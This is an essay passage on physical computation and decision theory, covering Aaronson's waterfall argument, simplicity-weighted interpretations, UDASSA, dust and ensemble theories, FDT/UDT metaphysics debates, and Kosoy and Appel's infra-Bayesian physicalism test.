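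Aaronson asks how anyone would use a waterfall to play chess. We would need one procedure to turn a chess position into an initial state of the water, and another to turn the final state into a good move. He thinks these procedures would almost certainly have to compute the move themselves. He therefore conjectures that for any chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that needs about as much time and memory, in which case the water contributes nothing to the computation.

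This is only a conjecture, and it assumes a reasonable way of writing down positions and states. An unreasonable one can do some of the computation in the notation itself. For example, if we write whole numbers as lists of their prime factors, factoring a number takes no further work.

Complexity theorists faced a similar difficulty when they tried to identify the hardest problems that computers can solve quickly. They compare two problems by asking whether a solver for one, combined with a translator between the two, would help solve the other. But if the translator can do anything a fast computer can do, it can find the answer without the solver, so all quickly solvable problems count as equally hard. The theorists therefore restrict the translator, for instance to a very small working memory. Aaronson concludes that the claim that a waterfall plays chess has content only if the translator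 couldn't play chess without the waterfall.

For the even-odd machine, we could require a translator that handles one letter at a time and remembers nothing. Such a translator works for the light switch, because it can turn each a into a press and read the switch's position at the end. It fails for the rock, because it would have to keep track of the a's itself.

*Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, an online essay, uses Aaronson's argument to support a point like Copeland's, that the computing took place wherever someone worked out the mapping. A reader objected that the mapping does nothing to the popcorn and needn't exist at all, just as a brain can think without anyone interpreting it. The objection works against a test based on where somebody once did the computing, but not against Aaronson's, which depends on whether *any* easy translator could get the answer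 from the object, even if nobody has built one.

Another reader complained that the argument rules out some interpretations without settling which of the others are correct. The essay's author replied that we can recognize something that isn't on fire without being able to define fire, but granted that "refuting" was perhaps too strong. That concession seems fair, since ruling out a rock as an instance doesn't help an agent choose between two good candidates.

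### Choosing the simplest interpretation

Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, proposes a criterion for comparing the good candidates. An interpretation consists of two functions. The first maps physical states to states of an abstract machine, and the second maps the machine's inputs to interventions on the physical system. For the light switch, the first labels the two positions Even and Odd, and the second matches the letters to presses and pauses. Together, the two functions must satisfy the counterfactual requirement. Among the interpretations that satisfy it, Millhouse prefers the one with the shortest description.

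This seems to deal with Godfrey-Smith's converters for the bucket of water. The input converter is part of the second function and the output converter is part of the first, so if the converters are enormous, the interpretation is too.

*Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* (Millhouse, 2018) explains that the criterion makes implementation a matter of degree and compares an interpretation's length with the complexity of the machine. A reader of the popcorn essay suggested a similar ratio. Suppose we have a recording of a brain and a recording of a sandstorm. The ratio is the length of the shortest program that prints the brain recording using the sandstorm recording, divided by the length of the shortest program that prints it without the sandstorm recording. If both programs take a billion bits, the ratio is 1 and the sandstorm recording doesn't help. With a recording of a computer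 that simulates the same brain, a few thousand bits might be enough, and the ratio would be close to 0.

The criterion could wrongly exclude ordinary computers, because their mappings can look complicated too. An operating system moves a program's data around in memory, so the cell that holds a certain number now may hold something else a moment later. David Joslin argued in 2006 that such features cause serious trouble for accounts that rely on mappings. Millhouse replies that Joslin overstates the complexity. This is plausible, because the computer keeps a table of where it has put everything, and a short mapping can use that table. Joslin also imagined a program that calculates digits of π while moving from one computer to the next with its results. Millhouse thinks the computation would meet the criterion on each computer.

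Simplicity doesn't settle every case. The two readings of Shagrir's voltage circuit differ only in where they draw the line between 0 and 1. Their descriptions are almost equally long, so the circuit is still both an AND gate and an OR gate. MacAskill's two calculators also get almost equal weight, since reversing the minus sign adds only a few bits to the description.

### Finding agents in a grid of cells

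Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, asks which parts of a given world are agents, whereas Millhouse asks how well a system fits a given machine. Oesterheld wants to add up how well the world satisfies everyone's preferences, so he has to identify the agents in it. His world is a *cellular automaton*, typically a grid of cells, each in one of finitely many states, with a rule that gives the next state of the whole grid. The rule doesn't mark any group of cells as an agent, so he considers every finite pattern of cells.

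For each pattern s, he uses Bayes' rule to ask how probable it is that s has the goal u, where u gives a value to every possible history of the grid:

P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximize u would have put s there. P(u) is the prior probability of the goal, which is higher for goals with short descriptions. P(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

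Suppose a thousand patterns fit in a certain space, and ten of them keep a nearby cell lit. We can give the goal "keep the cell lit" a prior of 1/8 and indifference a prior of 7/8. A chooser with the goal picks each of the ten patterns with probability 1/10, and an indifferent chooser picks each of the thousand with probability 1/1,000. If we find one of the ten, the probability that the chooser had the goal is about 93%. If five hundred patterns kept the cell lit instead of ten, the probability would be only 22%. Oesterheld makes the same point with entropy, which increases almost everywhere, so we don't suppose that everything wants to increase it.

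The prior gives little weight to goals tailored to the object. "This rock wants to do exactly what it does" fits the rock perfectly, but describing everything the rock does takes many bits.

Oesterheld acknowledges that nobody can compute the probabilities, even for a simulated grid. He also worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences could outweigh the others, because the sum covers every pattern. And P(s | u) depends on what a rational chooser would do, which defenders of CDT and EDT disagree about. An FDT agent would therefore have to settle its decision theory before using the method to find its instances. It would also learn what a pattern wants but not how the pattern chooses. For example, a CDT agent and an FDT agent want the same thing in the copy dilemma, but only the FDT agent cooperates.

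### The length of an observer's address

Another proposal, UDASSA, uses description length to assign a probability to being a particular observer. Its name combines "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Dai first proposed it on a mailing list, and the researcher Paul Christiano apparently reinvented it in 2011. Finney (2005) stated the view for the same list in *UD + ASSA*.

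To get the universal distribution, we feed random bits to a computer that can run any program. The probability that it prints a given string is that string's *measure*, which is roughly 2⁻ᵏ if the shortest program for the string has k bits. Under the self-selection assumption, we should think of our present moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments, with each moment's chance given by its measure. Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* suggests that the programs that matter most for observers like us have two parts. The first generates a universe, and the second works like an address that picks an observer out of it.

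Rocks get little weight as observers under UDASSA, because a program that extracts a human experience from a rock has to contain nearly all of the experience. Christiano was more interested in what happens to real copies. In an infinite universe, someone may have infinitely many copies, and we can't give them all the same positive probability. Under UDASSA, distant copies generally get less weight because they need longer addresses, so the total stays finite.

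He also considers a computer two atoms thick that simulates a person and can be split into two computers, each one atom thick. It would be odd if the split created a second person's worth of moral importance. UDASSA avoids this because there are two equally short addresses, one for each layer, both before and after the split. But it follows that the thick computer counts twice as much as a thin one. Dai asked whether someone on a thick computer would be indifferent between moving to a thin one and letting a coin toss decide whether to shut the simulation down.

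The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who assessed the proposal in 2021, is open to using the universal distribution to assign prior probabilities, and grants that it helps with infinite worlds. He is more sceptical about using it to decide who one is, because it treats people with identical experiences unequally. In one example, a person wakes once in Room 1 and once in Room 2, and can't tell the wakings apart. Suppose the shortest address is the room number in binary, and each extra digit divides the probability by three. Room 2 is "10" in binary, so the person should be 75% confident of being in Room 1. A bet that wins $30 in Room 1 and loses $70 in Room 2 then has an expected value of $5, but a person who takes it at both wakings is certain to lose $40 overall.

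Carlsmith also complains that nobody knows what the real addresses are, though nobody thinks they are room numbers. The shortest program might find people by their position, by their causal structure, or by a random draw from some class of observers, and each method gives different probabilities. He contrasts this with ordinary Bayesian reasoning, where a rough calculation resembles the ideal one. Here, we can only guess the result of the ideal calculation. This seems to me the more damaging complaint, because someone might come to accept that copies have unequal weight, but not probabilities that nobody can estimate.

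Dai gave up UDASSA in favour of UDT. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2* (2007), he calls UDASSA flawed but a possible stepping stone to something more general.

On his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik uses weights without looking for a correct set of them. He thinks consciousness is something we attribute to physical systems, not a fundamental feature of the world. When a system has several interpretations, he suggests weighing them by their simplicity, their reliability, and how well they hold up under other circumstances, among other things. On this view, people can disagree about how much to care about each possible mind in a system without anyone being wrong about a physical fact.

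### The rock that pays 10

We can now give the rock in the bank's scheme a weight w = 2⁻ᵏ instead of counting it fully. Cooperating is still worth 3, and defecting is worth 1 + 10w:

| Length of the mapping, k | Weight, w | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 11 | Defect |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3 | 6 | Defect |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3 | 3.5 | Defect |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3 | 2.25 | Cooperate |
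| 10 | 1/1,024 | 3 | About 1.01 | Cooperate |

Three bits are enough to restore cooperation, and any mapping from a rock to an agent's deliberation is far longer. The calculation gives the copy in the other room a weight of 1, as though it needed no mapping. That copy also needs a mapping, so k should be the number of extra bits the rock requires compared with the copy.

Defecting is the better choice whenever the payment is larger than 2ᵏ⁺¹, so the bank can offset each extra bit of protection by doubling its offer. With 20 extra bits, a payment of just over two million is enough.

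A second mapping removes much of the problem. If "warm" can stand for "defect", it can also stand for "cooperate", and the two mappings have nearly the same length. If both have weight w, cooperating is worth 3 + 10w and defecting is worth 1 + 10w, so cooperating is better by 2 however long the mappings are. The payment affects the choice only to the extent that one mapping is shorter than the other.

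These calculations treat w as the probability that the rock's temperature depends on the agent's choice. None of the proposals defines w that way, and in some cases doing so leads to the wrong answer. Suppose the agent's exact copy is in Carlsmith's Room 10, which is "1010" in binary and therefore has 1/27 of the weight of a copy in Room 1. If the agent takes 1/27 as the probability that the copy's move follows its own, and otherwise expects the copy to defect, the expected payoff is 3/27, or about 0.11, for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so the agent defects. But the copy reasons exactly as the agent does regardless of its room number, so under FDT the agent should still compare a payoff of 3 for cooperating with 1 for defecting.

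The opposite mistake is also possible. The same short mapping works for both the dice table and the compiled table in Newcomb's problem, so they have equal weights, even though only the compiled table depends on the agent. A short mapping can show that a process is easy to read as the agent's choice, but not that the process would have gone differently if the agent had chosen differently.

Weights make more sense when an agent asks which of its instances it is, for example whether it might be the simulation whose choice decides what Newcomb's predictor puts in box B. Suppose the agent cares about what the real agent receives, counts only what its own act causes, and adopts UDASSA. If the simulation's address is d bits longer than the real agent's, one-boxing is better when 1,000,000 × 2⁻ᵈ is greater than 1,000, which is true only when d is nine or less. In this case w is a probability, but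 an agent would need to know the length of an address to within one bit to use it.

### Short mappings, fast mappings and the choice of language

Ranking mappings by length can also give a different order from ranking them by speed. A proof-searching agent like Slepnev's may have a very short program and still deliberate for a trillion steps. We can map a rock to it with the instruction "run the agent's program for t steps, and label the rock's state at time t with the result". This mapping is hardly longer than the agent's program, however long the agent deliberates. A mapping for a working copy may be longer, because it has to describe where a messily organized piece of hardware stores its data. If we weight instances by length alone, the rock could then get more weight than the copy. Dividing by the complexity of the agent's program doesn't help, because both mappings are for the same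 agent.

Aaronson's test handles this case correctly, because reading the copy's answer from its hardware is quick, while labelling the rock takes the whole trillion steps. We could combine the two ideas by adding one bit to k each time the running time doubles, but a trillion steps would add only about 40 bits, which might not make up the difference. A strict limit on the translator's running time works better, though someone has to choose the limit.

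Description length also depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for the rock's mapping, that mapping might take one bit. Changing languages adds at most a constant to every length, which is the length of a program that translates one language into the other. LessWrong's *UDASSA* uses a similar limit to explain what is universal about the universal distribution. But a constant of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰, and in the copy dilemma a single bit was enough to reverse the choice. Even after choosing a language, an agent can't always work out the lengths, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

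Constants matter less when we use description length to rule out coincidence. For a combinatorial-state automaton with ten two-valued parts, a given mapping to an economy has about a one in 10³⁰⁸² chance of working by luck. There are an enormous number of possible mappings, but fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ can be specified by programs shorter than a thousand bits, so the chance that any of these works by luck is less than one in 10²⁷⁸¹. A constant of a hundred bits would hardly change this result.

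An agent that found such a short mapping would have excellent evidence that the match had an explanation. The economy might be running the same deliberation, or someone might have built part of the economy from a recording of an earlier version of the agent. In the second case, the agent would still have to ask whether its present choice affects what the economy does.

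## Deciding when every computation is realized somewhere

Suppose an agent stops trying to exclude the rock or give it less weight, and accepts that every computation, including its own deliberation, runs somewhere. It still has to choose, and it needs to know whether accepting this should change its choice.

### Dust and the ensemble of all structures

Two claims could lead the agent to conclude that every computation is realized somewhere. The dust claim is that any rock runs every computation, because some interpretation maps the rock's states to those of the computation. The ensemble claim is that every mathematical structure exists in its own right, whether or not anything in our universe matches it.

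The dust claim gets its name from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994). Its central character, Paul Durham, runs a software copy of himself and has the computer calculate the copy's successive moments with gaps between them, on different machines and out of order. The copy counts aloud throughout and notices no difference. Durham concludes that the right events make up a mind and the world it sees wherever and in whatever order they happen, even if nobody arranges them. He later runs a simulated universe briefly and shuts it down, confident that the rest of its history will turn up among the dust of ordinary events.

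The roboticist Hans Moravec defended a similar view as philosophy in his 1998 essay *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*. He held that simulated people exist for themselves whether or not anyone outside can decode the simulation, and that any object contains any simulation under a suitable decoding. But if the decoding supplies all the structure, any other object would serve just as well, and perhaps no object is needed. This gives someone who accepts the dust theory a reason to move on to the ensemble claim.

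The cosmologist Max Tegmark reached the ensemble claim by another route. In *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?* (1997, published in a physics journal in 1998), he postulates that all structures that exist mathematically also exist physically. He means that observers in any structure complex enough to contain them will perceive themselves as living in a physically real world. The structures include worlds with different equations from ours and worlds with different starting conditions.

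Tegmark's postulate and the dust claim don't imply each other. Someone who accepts Tegmark's postulate can also accept Chalmers's account of implementation, and so hold that a working parity-checker exists in countless structures but not in the rock on the windowsill. It is also consistent to accept the dust claim and believe in a single universe with one set of laws. The two claims raise different worries for an agent. A rock that runs the agent's deliberation is in the agent's own world, where a bank might make payments based on the rock's temperature. Another mathematical structure can't affect anything in the agent's world, but it may contain people whose lives go better or worse depending on what the agent's algorithm returns.

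Dai designed UDT with the ensemble claim in mind, as he recalled in a comment under *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a 2026 post by Elias Schmied. His original proposal treated Tegmark's multiverse as the default setting for a general decision theory. He gave two reasons: we can't rule out that all mathematical structures exist, and an agent might care directly about what happens in them even if they don't exist physically.

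### A weighted sum over worlds

Under UDT, an agent ranks policies by a weighted sum of values, and existence is not a separate term in that sum. The agent therefore can't decide anything from learning that an instance exists somewhere until it also knows how much weight the instance has and what depends on it.

Suppose the agent can accept or refuse an offer. It gives weight 0.6 to a world in which accepting gains 10, and 0.3 to a world in which accepting loses 12. The remaining 0.1 goes to deviant interpretations, such as mappings under which rocks and waterfalls implement the agent's deliberation. Their total value, v, is the same whether the agent accepts or refuses.

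| | Weight | Value if the agent accepts | Value if it refuses | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World where the offer is good | 0.6 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| World where the offer is bad | 0.3 | −12 | 0 | −3.6 |
| Deviant interpretations | 0.1 | v | v | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 2.4 + 0.1v | 0.1v | 2.4 |

The deviant part cancels, and accepting is better by 2.4. If v is a million, the totals are 100,002.4 and 100,000, but the difference is still 2.4. If an agent excludes the deviant interpretations and rescales the other weights to add up to 1, the difference is about 2.67. The agent still accepts, so this choice doesn't depend on whether the believer in dust or the sceptic is right.

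The cancellation depends on the assumption that v doesn't change with the policy. If accepting made the deviant part worse by more than 24, the agent should refuse. The assumption is reasonable for mappings like Putnam's, because the rock's temperature stays the same and only our labels would change. It is less secure if the mapping covers a whole world, with the agent and its payoffs inside the rock. Under some of these mappings, accepting leads to disaster. But each has a counterpart of nearly the same length under which refusing does, so the two roughly cancel, like the two readings of the warm rock. This symmetry argument is not a proof, and a slight difference in weight could matter if the disasters were large enough.

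Even if every structure exists, an agent's choice determines what happens in the structures with most of the weight. The ensemble claim seems to encourage fatalism because the agent accepts in one structure and refuses in another, and its choice doesn't change which structures exist. But its output determines what happens in every world program that runs its algorithm unaltered. A program in which the agent gives the other answer has to contain an exception at that point. If the exception takes 20 extra bits to write, and weights halve with each extra bit, that program has about a millionth of the weight of the program without the exception.

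### Why the weights can't all be equal

An agent that sees no reason to prefer one interpretation to another might give them all equal weight. With the good world, the bad world and N deviant interpretations, each gets weight 1/(N + 2), and the score for accepting minus the score for refusing is (10 − 12)/(N + 2). If there are 98 deviant interpretations, accepting scores 0.02 lower than refusing. The recommendation has reversed because equal weights leave out the agent's reasons for giving the good world twice the weight of the bad one. As N grows, the difference shrinks towards zero, until the agent has almost no reason to prefer any policy to any other.

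Equal weights cannot sum to 1 over infinitely many interpretations, because the total is infinite if each weight is positive and zero if each weight is zero. The agent might instead average over longer and longer portions of a list of worlds. Suppose accepting gains 10 in infinitely many worlds and loses 12 in infinitely many others. If the list alternates between gains and losses, the average approaches −1 and the agent should refuse. If the list has two gains for every loss, the average approaches 8/3 and the agent should accept. Both lists contain exactly the same worlds, since neither kind runs out, so the agent's choice would depend on the order of the list.

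Egan later made a related argument against his own dust theory on his website. If every arrangement of dust that contains observers were equally real, he argues, arrangements in which observers see chaos would vastly outnumber those with uniform laws. Our world is far more orderly than is necessary for people to exist. This counts strongly against a dust theory that gives all these arrangements equal weight, but a defender can avoid the objection by giving orderly arrangements more weight.

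### What the weights measure

Such a defender has to explain what it means for one world to have more weight than another. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (Dai, 2009) lists four interpretations that Dai had held at various times. On the first, only one possible world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is. On the second, all are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one we are in. On the third, worlds are real to different degrees, and the weights measure how real each one is. On the fourth, all are real, and the weights express how much we care about each.

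Dai mainly objects that all four are arbitrary. An agent that hasn't observed anything yet should start with weights that represent complete ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains information. For example, if the weights come from program lengths, anyone who studied them could work out which programming language was used. We might answer that evolution gave us sensible starting weights. Dai replies that evolution would then have been approximating a process of learning from evidence, which also needed starting weights.

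On the view that weights measure reality, an agent can be wrong about them, as it can about a temperature. A defender of the ensemble claim may find this attractive. Critics of Tegmark say that most observers in his multiverse would be Boltzmann brains, which form by chance out of drifting particles, complete with false memories. A chance fluctuation is far more likely to produce one brain than a whole universe. *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, answers that Tegmark's universes don't arise from fluctuations, so whole universes may be more likely than lone brains. That is possible, but it only shows that a favourable measure could exist, and nobody has found a way to discover the true one.

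Dai leaned towards caring, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. One reader objected that this permits wishful thinking, since if no fact settles which world is real, people could care only about worlds in which everything turns out well. Dai asked whether the reader would put all his money into lottery tickets if he learned that every possible world exists. If not, he already cares about the worlds where the tickets lose, and perhaps he cares about simple worlds more than complicated ones. Dai's answer explains why most people wouldn't buy the tickets, but it gives no grounds for saying that someone who does is mistaken.

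We can't tell from the agent's choices which interpretation is correct, because the sum contains only products of weights and values. A world with weight 0.6 and a gain of 10 contributes 6, and so does a world with weight 0.3 and a gain of 20. We can describe the same agent as believing the first world is more real or as caring more about what happens there.

In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, David Matolcsi argues that betting doesn't help either. He uses the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she forgets each waking. Suppose that at each waking she chooses between two bets. One gives her a chocolate if the coin landed heads, and the other gives her a chocolate if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below p. We can call the p at which she is indifferent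 between the bets her probability of heads.

If two chocolates that she eats and forgets are worth twice as much as one, she is indifferent when p/2 + 2p/2 = 1/2, so p is 1/3. If the second adds nothing, she cares only about eating at least one and is indifferent when p/2 + (1 − (1 − p)²)/2 = 1/2, so p is about 0.382. Her probability of heads therefore depends on how much she values a repeated experience. An agent that assigns probabilities to its instances faces the same problem whenever some of them are duplicates. Matolcsi concludes that for such questions we should ask which action is at stake instead of asking for a probability.

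The physicist Markus Müller interprets the weights differently, as specifying what an agent should expect to experience next. His *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026) describes a dying patient who has paid a company to scan his brain and simulate him afterwards. The patient asks his doctor whether he will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor laughs and says that there is a human being now and there will be a computer running a program later, and that there is nothing more to know.

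Müller thinks the patient has asked a proper question, but he points out that no outside test could answer it, because the simulated person would say yes whether the patient had woken up or had died and been replaced. His theory, *algorithmic idealism*, starts from the agent's present state and applies universal induction, a mathematical version of learning from past data that favours simple patterns. Scientists use induction to predict ordinary experiments, and he proposes to assume that it works in these private cases too. He argues that observers will then typically find themselves in what looks like an external world with simple laws.

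On this view, the number of instances does not matter in itself. Müller says that one should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many there are, and that shutting down a simulation does not in general end the lives of those inside it. Durham would have agreed about the simulation, but only because he thought its later moments had to occur somewhere in the dust. Müller admits that nobody else can check his private predictions, and asks us to trust them because his theory also gets the public ones right. This is some support, but another theory could make the same predictions about every public experiment and a different one about the patient.

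Müller's weights also can't simply replace the ones in UDT. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that considers only what it will experience next expects to be $100 poorer if it pays, because the $10,000 is in a branch that it will never see. Müller's theory describes what an agent should expect to experience, and the agent would need a further reason to care about anything else.

### Whether an agent is an algorithm

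All this assumes that what happens to other runs of an agent's algorithm matters to the agent. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher whom Schmied quotes, thinks that most decision theorists haven't considered the idea that "I am an algorithm" rather than a physical object. He reads Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT mainly as an argument for this idea.

Anthony DiGiovanni, who also writes about decision theory, says he is puzzled by how confident the view's supporters are. He shares the intuition that an agent should cooperate with its exact copy, but denies that this supports the view, because someone who regards herself as a physical object can cooperate for the reasons EDT gives. He suspects that algorithms are only abstractions we use to describe physical processes. When another participant argued that an infinite universe must contain exact physical duplicates of everyone, DiGiovanni replied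 that a duplicate of him still isn't him.

Dai answered that he had adopted the algorithmic view because it seemed the only way to make decision theory well defined. An AI that knows its own source code can define the consequences of an act as whatever follows logically from "this code outputs that act", whereas even a superintelligence couldn't know every detail of itself as a physical system. Dai conceded that he didn't know how to apply such a theory to humans, who don't know their source code, and that this made him somewhat suspicious of the view.

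DiGiovanni thinks "decision" may just be a vague concept. He would ask what to expect if his brain went through the process he calls deciding to do something, given everything else he knows, including his own reasoning. Including his reasoning is meant to deal with cases like the smoking lesion. If an agent already knows how strongly it wants to smoke, it may learn nothing more from smoking about whether it has the lesion.

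The dust claim is much less troubling on DiGiovanni's view. If an agent is an algorithm and rocks run every algorithm, the agent seems to be in every rock. But if the agent is a particular brain, the rock is a separate object that someone could label to match the brain. The brain's decision is no evidence about the rock's temperature, so the agent can ignore the rock without a theory of implementation. However, without the claim that an agent is its algorithm, it is harder to explain why anyone should sacrifice something for the sake of a branch she knows is not real.

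### The dispute over metaphysics

Schmied thinks the debate about FDT has been missing this explanation. He describes a case in which Omega, a near-perfect predictor, threatens to reveal an embarrassing secret unless the agent pays $100. Omega has a slight disincentive to make the threat, and he makes it only if he predicts that the agent will pay.

Suppose Omega is 99% accurate and the agent would give $1,000 to keep the secret. An agent that would pay the $100 demanded receives the threat 99% of the time and loses $99 on average, while an agent that would refuse receives it 1% of the time and loses $10 on average. Once the threat has arrived, paying costs $100 and refusing costs $1,000, but FDT still recommends refusing.

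Its defenders often say that agents who refuse end up richer. Schmied replies that this is a reason to become such an agent beforehand, which everyone accepts. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, he suggests doing so with one "great commitment", which requires no unusual metaphysics. But this doesn't help an AI whose creator blackmails it immediately, because it never had a chance to commit.

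Schmied sees three ways to justify refusing in that case. Other branches of reality may exist, and the agent's refusal benefits the people in them. Refusing may make the present situation impossible, so that something else happened instead. Or the agent may be the abstract computation that determines whether the threat occurs, rather than the physical creature that receives it. He sets aside predictors who run a detailed simulation, since the agent could then suspect that it was inside one. All three justifications are claims about what exists. He is sympathetic to them but objects that Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as though it needed no such claims.

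He also mentions a fourth option, in which the agent cares about other branches without believing in them. He calls this a formal trick, because he doubts that anyone cares about what they don't feel to be real. This objection doesn't apply to Dai's version, in which all the worlds are real and caring only determines their weights. But that version involves a metaphysical claim of its own, as Schmied says it must.

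Several readers denied that refusing needs any metaphysics. One pointed out that in a deterministic world, CDT too requires an agent to consider acts it will never perform. Schmied answered that a CDT agent never tries to make its own present situation impossible, which seems a real difference. Another reader compared refusal to poker, where the best mixed strategy may tell a player to roll a die and fold on certain numbers even though raising would earn more, and no one thinks this requires other realities. The example doesn't work as stated, because in equilibrium a player who sometimes folds and sometimes raises with the same hand must expect equal payoffs from both, or mixing them would not be a best response. The player therefore loses nothing in expectation by obeying the die, whereas the blackmailed agent loses $900 by refusing.

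A third reader suggested that an agent could hold ordinary beliefs about reality and still judge acts by whether they belong to the most successful strategy. This is consistent, so an agent can follow FDT without believing in other branches. Schmied asked in what sense the strategy is successful for an AI that will only experience its downside. Someone who doesn't already accept that standard of success still needs a reason to adopt it.

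In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, which summarizes his series of posts, Schmied says that the required metaphysics is true. His argument begins with freak observers, computations that arise by coincidence and briefly resemble someone's experience. A storm might run one for a moment. He requires the storm to have the right counterfactual structure, so he isn't relying on a mapping like Putnam's. The blackmailed agent can't be certain that it isn't a freak observer in a universe where Omega hasn't yet threatened the person it takes itself to be. If it is, its decision to refuse matches what Omega predicts that person would do, so Omega leaves that person alone.

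The argument gives the agent some reason to refuse, but how much depends on the weights. With the figures above, refusing costs an extra $900 if the agent is where it seems to be and saves the other person $89 on average if it is a freak observer. If w is the weight of the freak case, refusing is better only when 89w is greater than 900(1 − w), or when w is above 91%. Schmied avoids needing such a large weight by letting the weights depend on the policy, so that worlds with blackmail lose most of their weight if the agent refuses, but this is already the updateless calculation. The possibility of being a freak observer shows that the other worlds might matter, but the agent still has to accept updateless weights before it refuses.

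Dai raised a problem that even Tegmark's multiverse can't solve. Suppose Omega bases counterfactual mugging on the twentieth digit of π instead of a coin, with even for heads and odd for tails. Before calculating the digit, an agent might weight even and odd equally and resolve to pay. With a coin, it could suppose that the other outcome happens in another world. But no mathematical structure contains a π whose twentieth digit is odd, so there is no other world where paying helps.

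Schmied suggested that the agent might be wrong about the digit, since it can't hold the whole calculation in mind at once. It could then pay for the sake of a real world in which it had made a mistake. Martín Soto's 2023 draft *Logically Updateless Decision-Making* describes an obstacle to supposing a false digit in this way. To simulate an agent in a world where the digit is odd, Omega must alter whichever part of the agent's reasoning calculates the digit, so that the agent can't work out the truth in its head. Soto knows of no principled way to identify that part. Omega would need to know which computation each part of the agent performs.

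## A formal test of which computations the universe runs

Omega and an FDT agent looking for its instances would both benefit from a way to tell which computations a physical system performs. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a mathematical test in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021). Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program returned a different output. The test doesn't require an interpretation mapping, but it relies on an unusual way of representing uncertainty.

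### Sets of probability distributions

A Bayesian agent represents its uncertainty by a single probability distribution. This is a problem when the agent is part of the world it is reasoning about. The world is larger than the agent, so the agent can't contain a full description of it, and the true description is missing from its hypotheses. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* introduces *infra-Bayesianism* to handle such cases, and Kosoy and Appel use it in their test.

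In the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan and Kosoy discuss an agent that sees one bit a day. The bits on even days follow a pattern that the agent could learn, but none of its hypotheses is right about the odd days. A Bayesian agent may then fail to learn the even-day pattern, because a hypothesis that is wrong about even days can end up more probable by fitting the odd days better.

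An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of distributions. In this example, the set could contain every distribution that follows the pattern on even days, whatever it predicts for odd days. Economists call uncertainty without definite probabilities *Knightian uncertainty*. The agent judges each act by its worst expected result over the set. Suppose a bet pays 10 if tomorrow's bit is 1 and 0 otherwise. If the probability of a 1 could be anything from 0.3 to 0.6, the agent values the bet at 3. If the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, the agent values the bet at 0.

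### Programs and physics in one hypothesis

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a hypothesis is a joint belief about the outputs of programs and the state of the physical world. The belief about programs covers every way of assigning an output to each program. Only one assignment is mathematically correct, but an agent that hasn't run the programs may not know which. Programs that run forever are also assigned an output, which is harmless because no observation could contradict it. The belief about the physical world covers its possible histories, which different hypotheses may describe in different terms, such as tennis balls or quantum fields.

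The two parts can be linked. While a computer is running a program, the agent may not know the program's output or the number that will appear on the screen, but still be sure that the two will match. Kosoy and Appel use such links to determine which programs are running.

### One program and one physical bit

Suppose a program P returns 0 or 1, and the agent doesn't know which and has no probability for either. There is one physical bit, such as a lamp that is off (0) or on (1). We can compare two hypotheses. Under "copy", the lamp always matches the output of P. Under "constant", the lamp is off whatever P returns.

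The *bridge transform* is a rule that turns such a hypothesis into a belief about which facts about programs are *physically manifest*, meaning that the state of the physical world fixes them. It pairs each combination of P's output and the lamp's state with a list of the outputs that the physical world leaves open. The list {0, 1} means that the lamp doesn't determine what P returns, and {0} means that it fixes the output as 0. If the list has only one output, the universe runs P.

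A list must include the actual output and pass a test. If we replace the actual output with any other output on the list and keep the lamp as it was, the hypothesis must also allow the new combination.

| Hypothesis | Output and lamp | Proposed list | After changing the output | Does the list pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0, off | {0, 1} | 1, off | No |
| Copy | 0, off | {0} | Nothing to change | Yes |
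| Constant | 0, off | {0, 1} | 1, off | Yes |
| Constant | 0, off | {0} | Nothing to change | Yes |

Under "copy", the only lists that pass are those with a single output, so the universe definitely runs P. Under "constant", the longer list passes, so the universe need not run P. The shorter list also passes, so the transform doesn't rule out that P is running.

The test also gives intermediate answers. Suppose the lamp matches the output 90% of the time. It is on with probability 0.1 if P returns 0, and 0.9 if P returns 1. These two distributions have an overlap of 0.2, so the universe runs P with a probability of at least 0.8. A lamp that copies P with probability 0.8 and otherwise follows a fair coin would behave the same way. If the lamp matched only 50.1% of the time, the minimum probability would be 0.002.

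### Why ordinary probabilities make everything run

Now suppose the agent assigns probability 1/2 to each output of P and is still certain that the lamp is off. The lamp has nothing to do with P, so the list {0, 1} ought to pass. To test it, we apply a rule that changes every output to 0. The combination "0, off" then has probability 1, but only 1/2 under the agent's hypothesis, so the list fails.

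The shorter lists pass because the definition discards any case whose new output isn't on the list. If the list is {0} when P returns 0 and {1} when it returns 1, changing every output to 0 leaves "0, off" with its original probability of 1/2. No other choice of lists accounts for the full probability of 1. P therefore counts as running under the transform, although the lamp would be off either way. The same happens with any other single distribution over the outputs.

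Kosoy has remarked that the transform degenerates with ordinary probabilities, so more or less all programs are always running. If we ask whether the universe is running 2 + 2, she says, the answer is always yes.

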